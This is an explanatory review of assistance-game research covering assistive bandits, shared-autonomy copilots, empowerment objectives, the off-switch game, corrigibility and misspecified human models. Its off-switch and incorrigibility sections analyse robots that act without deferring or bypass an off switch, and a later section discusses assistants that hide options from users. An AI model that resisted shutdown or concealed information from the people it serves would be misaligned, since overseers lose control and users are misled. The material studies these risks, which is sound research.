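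Now suppose that she is learning, and always suggests the arm with the best average payout so far. A safe arm always pays 0.5. A new arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so it pays 0.7 on average. She suggests the new arm first, it pays nothing, and she suggests the safe arm next. Once the robot switches to the safe arm, she learns nothing more about the new one, so she keeps suggesting the safe arm. The robot keeps pulling it because it is now her most frequent suggestion. The pair loses an average of 0.2 per round forever. The proof shows that the pair has a positive probability of getting stuck like this, so the average loss per round does not fall to zero.

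This person could get stuck without a robot too, so the proof shows only that the robot fails to help, not that she would have done better without it. A robot that knows she is learning can get her unstuck by continuing to pull every arm, but less and less often. She then eventually learns which arm is best, and the average loss per round falls to zero. The harm is clearer for a person who sometimes experiments. If the robot treats her experiments as mistakes and overrides them, she never sees payouts she would have seen alone. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* calls the proof the paper's main result for a similar reason, which is that the robot may prevent people from learning their own preferences.

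The simulations show this harm. The numbers below are changes in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the same simulated human playing alone.

| How the human chose | Robot trained with that kind of human | Robot trained with a human who knew the best arm but sometimes slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
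| Each arm as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A published model of how people play bandits | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Getting the human's learning strategy slightly wrong was sometimes harmless. A robot trained with the human in the top row also helped the humans in the next three rows. But a robot trained with the near-optimal human made almost everyone worse off.

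The human in the second row plays poorly and never settles on an arm, but with the right robot her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player without help. This is because her next suggestion reveals whether the last pull paid out, so the robot effectively sees every payout. Chan and colleagues prove that an ideal robot could do as well with her as the best possible player could alone. Across the strategies they tried, the pair's regret was lower when the human's early choices revealed more about the best arm (correlation −0.82), so a person who communicates well can be easier to help even if she plays badly.

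In another version, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. The trained robot first tried the arms for her, then watched what she chose, then pulled the arm that seemed best. A robot trained with a human who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage. All these humans were short programs. Chan wrote in a retrospective review that even a simple test with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

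### A pilot's commands as sensor readings

Other model-free robots have trained with real people. In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same machine, such as a drone. Earlier systems inferred the person's goal from her commands, which required a model of the physics, a model of the person and a list of possible goals. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a copilot without any of these.

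Their network receives the state of the vehicle with the pilot's current command appended to it, so the command is just another sensor reading. The network estimates Q for every action. The copilot does not simply take the best one, because people control a vehicle by watching what their commands do, and a copilot that kept ignoring them would make their commands less useful. It first finds the actions that satisfy

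Q′(action) ≥ (1 − α) × Q′(best action)

where Q′ is Q minus the Q of the worst action. It then takes whichever of these is most similar to the pilot's command. If the best action has a Q′ of 10 and α is 0.6, for example, a command with a Q′ of 7 goes through unchanged. A command with a Q′ of 1 does not, and the copilot substitutes the most similar action with a Q′ of at least 4. At α = 1 the pilot has full control.

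The training reward has two parts. Designers write the part that applies to any goal, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The other part depends on what the pilot wanted, and it can be as simple as a button press at the end of each attempt to mark whether the attempt succeeded. The copilot therefore needs feedback about the pilot's goal during training, but nobody has to list the possible goals. Once trained, the copilot chooses actions based on the vehicle's state and the pilot's command.

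Reddy and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses three thrusters to land between two flags. The copilot could not see the flags. A simulated pilot with slow reactions landed successfully in 15% of attempts alone and 29% with the copilot, while crashes fell from 75% to 19%. On its own, the copilot landed in the right place only 3% of the time, so even the slow pilot supplied useful information.

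Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot, using a version of the lander with tougher legs. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot. The pairs succeeded more often than the copilot flying alone, but also crashed more often. Participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

In a smaller study, four people flew a real drone. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. With the copilot, people first turned the camera towards the object, then mostly let the copilot fly the drone to the pad.

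The copilot's reading of commands could be specific to one kind of pilot. One simulated pilot only signalled left or right and never used the main engine. In games with this pilot, a copilot trained with it landed successfully 46% of the time, but a copilot trained with the slow-reacting pilot never did. Bayesian inference of the goal worked better than feeding in the raw commands when its assumptions were roughly right, as when the copilot had the list of possible landing sites and an approximate model of the slow-reacting pilot.

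A later system needs even less information about the person's goal. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a copilot to change the pilot's actions as little as possible while satisfying constraints that apply whatever the goal is. The copilot improved the performance of human and simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a drone-flying task. Constraints like these can teach a robot to prevent crashes, but they provide little incentive to help the pilot in other ways.

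### Rewarding the robot for a person's options

Empowerment gives the robot a more active objective. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition for a state s:

empowerment(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here A is a sequence of actions, p(A) is the probability of choosing each sequence, and S′ is the resulting state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information I is how much our uncertainty about S′ falls when we learn which actions the agent took.

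Suppose a person in a corridor can reach two rooms, and a heavy box blocks a doorway that leads to two more. If her choice fully determines where she ends up, then H(S′ | A, s) is zero and I equals H(S′ | s). This entropy is largest when she is equally likely to choose either room, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the robot clears the doorway, she can reach four rooms and her empowerment rises to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The robot can work out that moving the box would help without knowing which room she wants.

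Empowerment depends on control as well as the number of rooms. If her wheelchair steered so badly that every choice was equally likely to take her to any of the four rooms, her empowerment would be zero. Opening a door that is too narrow for her, or a second door into a room she can already enter, would not increase her empowerment.

Du and colleagues add this measure to the robot's reward:

reward = general terms + c × (the human's estimated empowerment)

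The general terms cover things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

They tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human trying to reach a goal square. A robot could move the blocks but could not see the goal. It estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. For comparison, other robots inferred the goal from her movements. Each figure below comes from 100 trials, and the average number of steps includes only successful trials.

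| Robot | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

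A goal-inferring robot failed when it put a block on the human's real goal. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, so neither did anything useful again. The empowerment robot avoided this failure but took longer. Its reward did not depend on her goal, but it needed to know where she and the blocks were, and it assumed that she could step into any free square next to her.

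Du and colleagues also tested empowerment in Lunar Lander. Calculating it exactly would have been too slow, so they estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. The copilot was also rewarded for landing at the right site, so its reward depended on the pilot's goal as well as on empowerment. The deployed copilot saw the lander's state and the pilot's last 20 actions, but not the landing site.

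Twenty people played 50 games with each of two copilots, one trained with the empowerment bonus and one without it. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). Participants said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. According to their comments, the copilot mostly steadied the lander but took away some of their control over the side thrusters.

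### Counting the options a person uses

The usual measure counts rooms even if the person would never enter them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) instead uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions the person actually takes and later states. In the corridor example, if she still chooses equally between the original two rooms after the robot clears the doorway, her effective empowerment stays at 1 bit. If she instead visits each new room 10% of the time and each old one 40% of the time, it rises to about 1.72 bits.

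For one human action a in state s, the measure is the average of

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

where s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The fraction is large when the action makes a later state much more likely than it would otherwise be. The robot maximizes a discounted sum of these terms over time, so it may act now to give the person more influence later.

Simulating random futures becomes impractical in complex settings, so Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning. They train a network to tell which later states followed which earlier states and actions, and its scores can then be used to estimate the mutual information. Training requires a record of states and human actions but no human reward. The trained robot chooses its actions from the current state without estimating the person's goal. The method outperformed earlier ones in more complex versions of the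 grid with obstacles, and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the human's average reward. The human must be Boltzmann-rational, the horizon must be long, every state must be reachable, and each state must be equally likely to be the one the human wants. The last condition is the hardest to accept for a real home, where people want some states, such as dinner on the table, much more often than others. The proof therefore relies on an assumption about what people want, even though the robot doesn't use one.

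### A code assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to large language models that help programmers. Such an assistant often suggests a long block of code that starts well but later relies on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. A programmer who accepts it then has to spend time fixing the mistake. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the programmer's next real decision.

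Training starts with programs that people have already written. The procedure picks a random point in a program and asks an existing language model how likely the text that follows is. It keeps the longest continuation for which

−log(probability of the whole continuation) < η

where η is a threshold chosen by the researchers. Suppose the model gives the next four pieces of text probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.95, then about 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the assistant trains on the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The reasoning is that predictable typing gives a person little influence over the final program, so the assistant should do it for her and bring her to a point where her choice matters.

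Empower trains its assistant without rewards, ratings or a record of which suggestions people accepted. Once deployed, the assistant is given only the program written so far. But the language model that scores the text serves as a black-box human model, because it predicts what a programmer will type next. Empower learns where the programmer's next action is hard to predict, which lets it avoid inferring what she wants.

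When another language model simulated the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning on example text. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study in which 18 people preferred the Empower assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

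The empowerment-based assistant had a higher acceptance rate, but it also made 38% fewer suggestions. Some of the higher rate may therefore come from making fewer suggestions when the next step is uncertain, which a designer could try without using empowerment. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that holds back in such cases, but weaker evidence that empowerment is the right explanation.

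### When more options are not what a person wants

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a stand-in for the human's reward, but it can be a poor one. Du and colleagues found that when c was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot, who wanted to land, and hovered instead, sometimes preventing a landing. A hovering lander has more empowerment than a landed one because it can still move in many directions.

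The same conflict arises in the fruit game. The person can choose to collect or leave each lemon on the grid. If the robot picks one up, it removes that choice, so a robot that maximized only her empowerment would have no reason to collect lemons for her. Finishing a task often means giving up alternatives, so a robot that only protects alternatives will be bad at finishing tasks. This weakness matters less when a person is trapped, or when the robot has little idea what she wants. If the robot has a short and correct list of possible goals, inferring the goal is better, as the grid experiment showed.

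Effective empowerment also works poorly for predictable people. Someone who always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, because her action carries no information about what happens next. If she was always going to the kitchen, the robot's score doesn't improve when it gets her there faster. People also sometimes want fewer options. Someone trying to quit smoking, for example, may want the robot to keep cigarettes out of reach.

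A robot that increases one person's options may also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the same environment. In one example, the bystander's actions could lead to many different future states before the assistant learned to help the user, but afterward they all led to the same state.

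## Why is a reward-inferring robot easier to reason about?

A reward-inferring robot could be easier to reason about in three ways. An analyst might be able to predict what a particular robot will do from the state and the robot's belief about the reward. Researchers might be able to prove that every robot of this design has a certain property. After a failure, an engineer might be able to trace the cause to the prior, the human model or the planner. A robot can have one of these advantages without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

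### Predicting, proving and tracing

Without running the reward-inferring robot in the fruit game, an analyst can work out how it would respond to the human's movements. Under its human model, each step the human takes towards the lemons multiplies the odds on lemons by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each step away multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. After two steps towards the lemons, the robot's probability for lemons is 0.88. One step away would lower this to 0.67, and a second would lower it to 0.37. If the robot then had to pick up either a lemon or a plum, it would pick up the plum.

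The belief is also a sufficient statistic, so most of the history is irrelevant once the belief is known. Ten steps, each towards the lemons or away from them, can form 1,024 different sequences. Under this human model, the belief depends only on how many of the ten steps were towards the lemons, so it can take only 11 values. We can't assume this about a recurrent network, because its memory may depend on the order of the steps.

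Woodward and colleagues described their model-free assistant with learning curves, traces of individual games and a comparison with an assistant that could see the target. They could also have fed the network all 1,024 sequences and recorded its moves, or trained a second network to read the target from its memory. That is practical on a small grid, but in a kitchen an analyst could test only a sample of histories and would have to assume the rest were similar. The reward-inferring robot can also be hard to predict in a long game, because working out its next move from its belief may require running the same computationally intensive planner that the robot uses.

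Suppose the robot can ask before picking up a lemon, the person answers truthfully, and asking doesn't reduce the reward. If the robot believes with probability b that the person wants lemons, picking one up without asking is worth 2b − 1. Asking is worth b, because the robot picks up the lemon after a yes and leaves it after a no. Since b is never smaller than 2b − 1, asking is never worse than picking the lemon up without asking, whatever the prior and whatever the person has done so far. This proof covers every robot of this design, so an analyst can know the result without testing any.

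Proofs about model-free robots usually start from the learning rule. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that Q-learning, which the fruit-collecting assistant uses, behaves as if it will always act optimally in the future. It therefore ignores the possibility that someone will later change its policy, so it has one less reason to resist such a change. But a robot that ignores correction also has no reason to seek it, unlike the robot that can ask.

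An engineer can trace a failure to part of the robot's calculation. Suppose the robot brings a lemon to someone who wanted a plum. If it assigned a probability of only 0.3 to the person wanting a lemon, the fault is in the planner. If it assigned 0.95, the engineer can check whether the prior favoured lemons too strongly, or whether people who want plums step towards the lemons more often than the human model's rate of 0.3. The robot's records show what it assumed, but the engineer needs data about people to find out which assumption was false.

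With a model-free robot, the engineer can replay the game with one input changed, or retrain the network with different partners, and see whether the mistake disappears. Woodward and colleagues blamed co-adaptation for the games in which their assistant collected the wrong fruit for real people. That is plausible, but confirming it would take another round of training.

### The off-switch game

The most important proof about reward-inferring robots concerns whether they will let a person switch them off. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when uncertainty about the goal removes this reason.

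In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is considering juicing all the fruit in the house. It assigns probability 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always decides correctly, she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

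Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only while ε is below 0.4. As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10ε | 40% |
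| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10ε | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than acting, whatever the robot believes about the action's value, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. If the robot is completely certain, deferring is optimal only with a perfectly rational human.

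The robot also has to treat the person's decision as evidence of what she wants. A perfect human in this example switches the robot off 40% of the time. If the robot instead thought of her as lightning that cuts the power 40% of the time regardless of whether the action is good, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from acting at once.

Real people make more mistakes when little is at stake. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 0.5, the error rate is about 0.7% when the action is worth +10 or −10, but about 38% when it is worth +1 or −1. A robot that is 99% confident in its own judgment of the action would defer to her on the larger decision and overrule her on the smaller one.

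Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, so dπ/dU measures how quickly that probability rises with U. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The right-hand term is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. The left-hand term is what it gains because they aren't random, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty.

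A robot's incentive to defer to a human can properly be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also can't simply make every robot very uncertain, because in a simulated version of the game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Raising its uncertainty further strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

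Other analyses reach similar conditions with different setups. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too certain won't defer to an irrational human and one that is too uncertain isn't useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what she wants. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if she isn't, it must be uncertain to have any chance of leaving the switch alone.

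*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a CIRL robot shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The robot must be able to work out a relevant hidden variable from its observations, and it must control whether it shuts down. The human must not request shutdown needlessly, and the robot must know what she has observed. The last condition is demanding because people often reach for an off switch after seeing something the robot has missed. A robot that fails one of these conditions may still shut down.

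The original game also lasts only one round, and the robot can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Rohin Shah similarly writes in the Alignment Newsletter that an attempt to shut the robot down should convince it that its current action is very bad, so it should stop that action, but it may still prevent the shutdown.

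### A robot that is wrong about the reward

These proofs assume that the robot's belief is the correct one given its evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ.

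The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1. It therefore takes that action whatever the person advises and whatever it believes about θ. Adding an off switch partway along the risky path doesn't help, because the robot still expects more reward from carrying on. It is properly uncertain about θ, but no value of θ would make it agree with the person. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games outweighs everything the pair can gain in the others.

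Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown commands automatically. The person can now order the safe action first, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path anyway. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the off switch, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot generously for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a working robot would shut down as well. Compensating it for exactly the reward it expects to lose works if bypassing the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if bypassing the switch raises its reward even slightly.

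Carey's worked cases use the sign error, and he adds that a wrong prior could cause the same problem "with trivial modification". The juicing example shows how a mistake in the prior, the human model or the planner can remove the incentive to defer. Suppose juicing really is good with probability 0.6 and the person errs 5% of the time.

| What is wrong with the robot | Its value for acting | Its value for deferring | What it does |
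|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5.5 | Defers |
| Prior: 99% confident instead of 60% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |
| Human model: expects 45% errors instead of 5% | 2 | 1.5 | Acts |
| Planner: treats her decision as random | 2 | 1.2 | Acts |

All the faulty robots juice the fruit without waiting, and each scores 3.5 less on average than the working robot. Someone watching them could not tell the faults apart, but an engineer who could read their calculations would see the difference immediately. This is good evidence for the tracing advantage, at least when the fault is in a number the robot stores.

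Some faults do not show up in any such number. Carey considers a safeguard in which the robot obeys the person for a while, checks how well its model predicts her actions, and obeys permanently if the predictions are poor. Suppose the robot mistakenly treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. Its predictions look perfect because it records the same action every time, and once the trial period ends, it takes the bad action forever. The two actions look identical in its records, so an engineer who trusted those records would find no error.

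Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues for a similar separation. It proves that maximizing a single reward cannot satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction across a class of problems with an off switch and an action for rewriting the reward. It proposes giving the robot several rewards in strict order of priority, so that safety rules out some actions before the robot considers the task. The off-switch game has no action for rewriting the reward, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier theorem.

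### Does a proof about the optimum apply to a trained robot?

The off-switch theorem describes what an ideal planner would do, but any robot in a large game can only approximate ideal planning. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, explains that scaling up assistance games requires both an accurate model of human users and good decisions under uncertainty. Errors in either could make a robot act when the theorem implies that it should defer.

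The theorem is still useful because it shows how large those errors can be before they change the robot's decision. In the juicing example, deferring to a perfect human beats acting by 4 when the robot is 60% confident. If the planner misjudges each option by less than 2, the robot still defers. At 99% confidence the margin is only 0.1, so errors slightly above 0.05 can reverse the decision. Approximations therefore matter most when the robot is nearly certain. Designers can check whether the planner's errors stay below half the margin, although proving this for a large neural network is much harder than measuring its average error.

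In small games, researchers can also compare a trained policy directly with the optimum, as Chan and colleagues did for their assistive bandit. They attributed the small remaining gap in reward to approximate training. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* says that the original paper should have shown more of these checks. The comparison requires an exact solution, so researchers can't make it for the large games where they would most want it.

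### Would an ideal model-free robot behave any differently?

A neural network could learn the optimal policy exactly. A model-free robot trained on enough simulated versions of the juicing problem would then wait in the same situations as the reward-inferring robot. The off-switch theorem would apply to both, because it concerns which choice earns the most reward, regardless of how the robot arrives at that choice. An analyst could also calculate the belief separately and use it to predict what the network will do.

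This objection is right about behaviour, but a reward-inferring robot is still easier to correct. As with the assistive bandit, what the network learns depends on the person simulated in training. If she errs 45% of the time, the network learns to act without her. In a reward-inferring robot, an engineer can change the assumed error rate from 0.45 to 0.05. With the network, the engineer has to correct the simulation, train again and check that nothing else has changed.

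Two robots that match in every test may also differ elsewhere. The Alignment Newsletter summarizes an essay by Paul Christiano about a system asked to draw original artwork. The system might copy an existing picture with small changes, and an overseer who sees only the result might approve it. By default, only the system has access to the process that produced the drawing, especially if it is a neural network. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, considers this the strongest argument for making such systems transparent. A robot's explicit belief about the reward provides some of that transparency, but only about what the belief covers.

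The practical advantage may not last. Shah expects the first powerful AI systems to consist of separate modules, but he expects systems trained as a whole to replace them on the same tasks as data and computing power increase. If he is right, designers may eventually have to choose between a robot they can inspect and one that works better.

### Helpful robots that hide information

Even a perfect reward-inferring robot can do things its user wouldn't expect. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies games in which the human and the robot each see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give her more information. A robot that shares her goals should still interfere in three situations.

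A robot may know something it can't tell the person it is helping. Suppose a person asks a software assistant for the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other programs. If the assistant can't send messages, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list so that she chooses one that works.

The robot may also benefit from learning what the human prefers. In another example, she chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, and the robot will later choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with a graphics processor. The robot can find out which kind she prefers by making one of her two options look like it has a graphics processor. This is uncomfortably close to lying to her, even though its purpose is to serve her better.

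The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual shows the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 gets an expected reward of about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual. The manual leads to a lower reward because she often chooses wrongly when she learns that the better setting is worth only 1. If she has only the summary, she always compares an expected value of 4 with 0, so the right choice is clearer.

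These incentives varied in a simulation with five products, where the human and the assistant each knew different things about the products and the assistant could hide some before the human chose. When her choices were close to random, the assistant did best by hiding as many as it could, which effectively made the choice for her. When she was more reliable, hiding too many products lost useful information that only she had. If the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, each additional hidden product lowered the reward.

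The proofs also show two conditions that remove these incentives. Some optimal pair of policies involves no interference if the assistant has no private information, or if the human and the assistant can communicate freely, but in practice messages take effort and people can misunderstand them. Even when the assistant interferes, a human who knows its policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though she will be less certain. These results assume that the human acts optimally, so they don't cover the person who makes mistakes with the manual.

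An optimal assistant sometimes takes extra steps to reveal bad news. In one example, a software installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, so she gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its own failures.

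These examples count against the idea that users will find an optimal assistant intuitive. But they support the claim about proofs, because researchers found the surprising behaviour and the conditions that produce it before anyone encountered it in a deployed system.

### Guarantees for a robot that never infers θ

Useful proofs also exist for robots that don't infer rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for an assistant that keeps no belief about θ. In each round of the game, the human sees θ and takes an action. The assistant sees that action and responds, and both then receive the same reward. θ may change from round to round, but it can't depend on what the players do.

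The assistant never sees θ, but it sees the reward it has just received. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the human can take. For example, if the human can press a red or a blue button, one learner tracks which fruit has produced reward after red, and the other does the same for blue. The assistant needs only its list of possible actions and the rewards it observes, not a prior over θ or a model of the human.

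Over many rounds, the pair's average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the average reward of the best fixed policies in hindsight. If those policies would average 0.9 per round, the pair's average would approach at least about 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

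The full theorem requires the assistant to keep up with a benchmark that changes several times during the game, because the human may change what her actions mean. This is a stronger condition than the one in the abstract, which says the result covers any "no-regret" assistant, meaning one whose average shortfall against a benchmark shrinks to zero. Learning can also be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand.

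This result shows that researchers can prove things about an assistant that doesn't infer rewards, but it applies to a different game. In a standard assistance game, the robot never observes its reward, whereas here someone or something has to score every round after deployment. The human must also follow a prescribed algorithm that calculates a joint plan from all the past values of θ and rarely changes the plan. People don't behave like this, so the proof assumes an unrealistic model of the human even though the robot has no human model.

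The guarantee also applies only to the average reward. It doesn't show what the assistant will do in a particular round, why it made a particular mistake, or whether it would let someone switch it off.

### Were the formalisms worth the effort?

In 2026, Lawrence Chan, first author of the assistive bandit study, judged that formalisms like assistance games had been too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and had not been very fruitful as theory. By 2022, the usual approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which involves no human acting alongside the robot and no explicit uncertainty about what the human wants. Chan's retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, describes the study's main idea, that robots should model how people learn their own preferences, as new at the time but not very useful, because modelling that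 learning explicitly is hard.

Work on assistance games continues, so Chan's claim that researchers have largely abandoned this kind of work is too strong. Shallow Review describes its aim as understanding what can go wrong when people are directly involved in training a model. The idea has also spread to user interface research. In *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Oulasvirta models the user and the assistant as two agents making decisions under uncertainty, and argues that this gives recommendation engines, adaptive systems and intelligent assistants a shared vocabulary.

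The formalism has produced specific answers that learning curves could not, such as how reliable a person must be before a robot should defer to her. This is a better reply to Chan than pointing to continued research, which doesn't prove that the research is valuable. Chan seems to be right so far on the practical point. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot starts with a sensible belief about what the person wants, and neither the theorem nor its later variants give an engineer a way to write that belief down for a real household.

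## Where does a wrong model of the human enter, and what does each error do?

A robot with a sensible starting belief can still go wrong, because it revises that belief every time the person acts. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the revision is

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × exp(β × Q(a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β × Q(a′; θ))

Here a is the action she took, Q(a; θ) is the reward she can expect from it if she wants θ, and the sum runs over every action a′ she could have taken.

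Each part of this formula can be wrong. The list of possible θ may omit the true one. β may be too high or too low, or her mistakes may not follow the pattern the formula assumes. The sum may include options she didn't have. Q depends on how the world responds to her actions, and she may be wrong about that. The formula also assumes θ stays the same in every round, although she may change her mind.

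*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the update depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Nobody can observe that part of the policy, so watching her more closely can't fully check the model.

### A reward that is missing from the list

Suppose the person in the fruit game wants a pear, but the robot considers only lemons and plums. As before, it expects a step towards the lemons with probability 0.8 if she wants lemons and 0.3 if she wants plums. While looking for pears, she steps towards the lemons half the time. After 40 steps, 20 of them towards the lemons, the robot is 99.6% sure that she wants plums.

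Neither hypothesis fits her behaviour well, but the plum hypothesis fits slightly better, and Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. If the robot had started with a third hypothesis, "something else", which predicts a step towards the lemons half the time, and had given all three equal probability, it would now give that one a probability of 97%. It still wouldn't have identified the pear, but it could stop fetching plums.

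*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu et al., 2018) studies what happens when people physically push a robot to correct it, but the robot's list of possible rewards leaves out what they care about. In one example, a person pushes the robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot's list includes its distance from the table but not its distance from her. The push happens to change both, so an ordinary learner concludes that she cares about the table. Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot is uncertain only about which reward on its list is right.

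Their solution uses the fact that her push was an odd way to change the distance from the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate a separate β for each push:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is her push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k and λ are constants. If ‖u\*‖² is 1 and ‖u‖² is 1.1, she wasted little effort and the estimate is high. If ‖u‖² is 5 instead, the estimate is 40 times lower. The less likely it is that the push concerned a known feature, the more the robot scales down its update.

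This greatly reduces unintended learning, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep its distance. An engineer could also mistake the low β for a fact about the person. The person pushed the robot exactly as she meant to, and her behavior looks erratic only because the robot has no feature for what she wanted.

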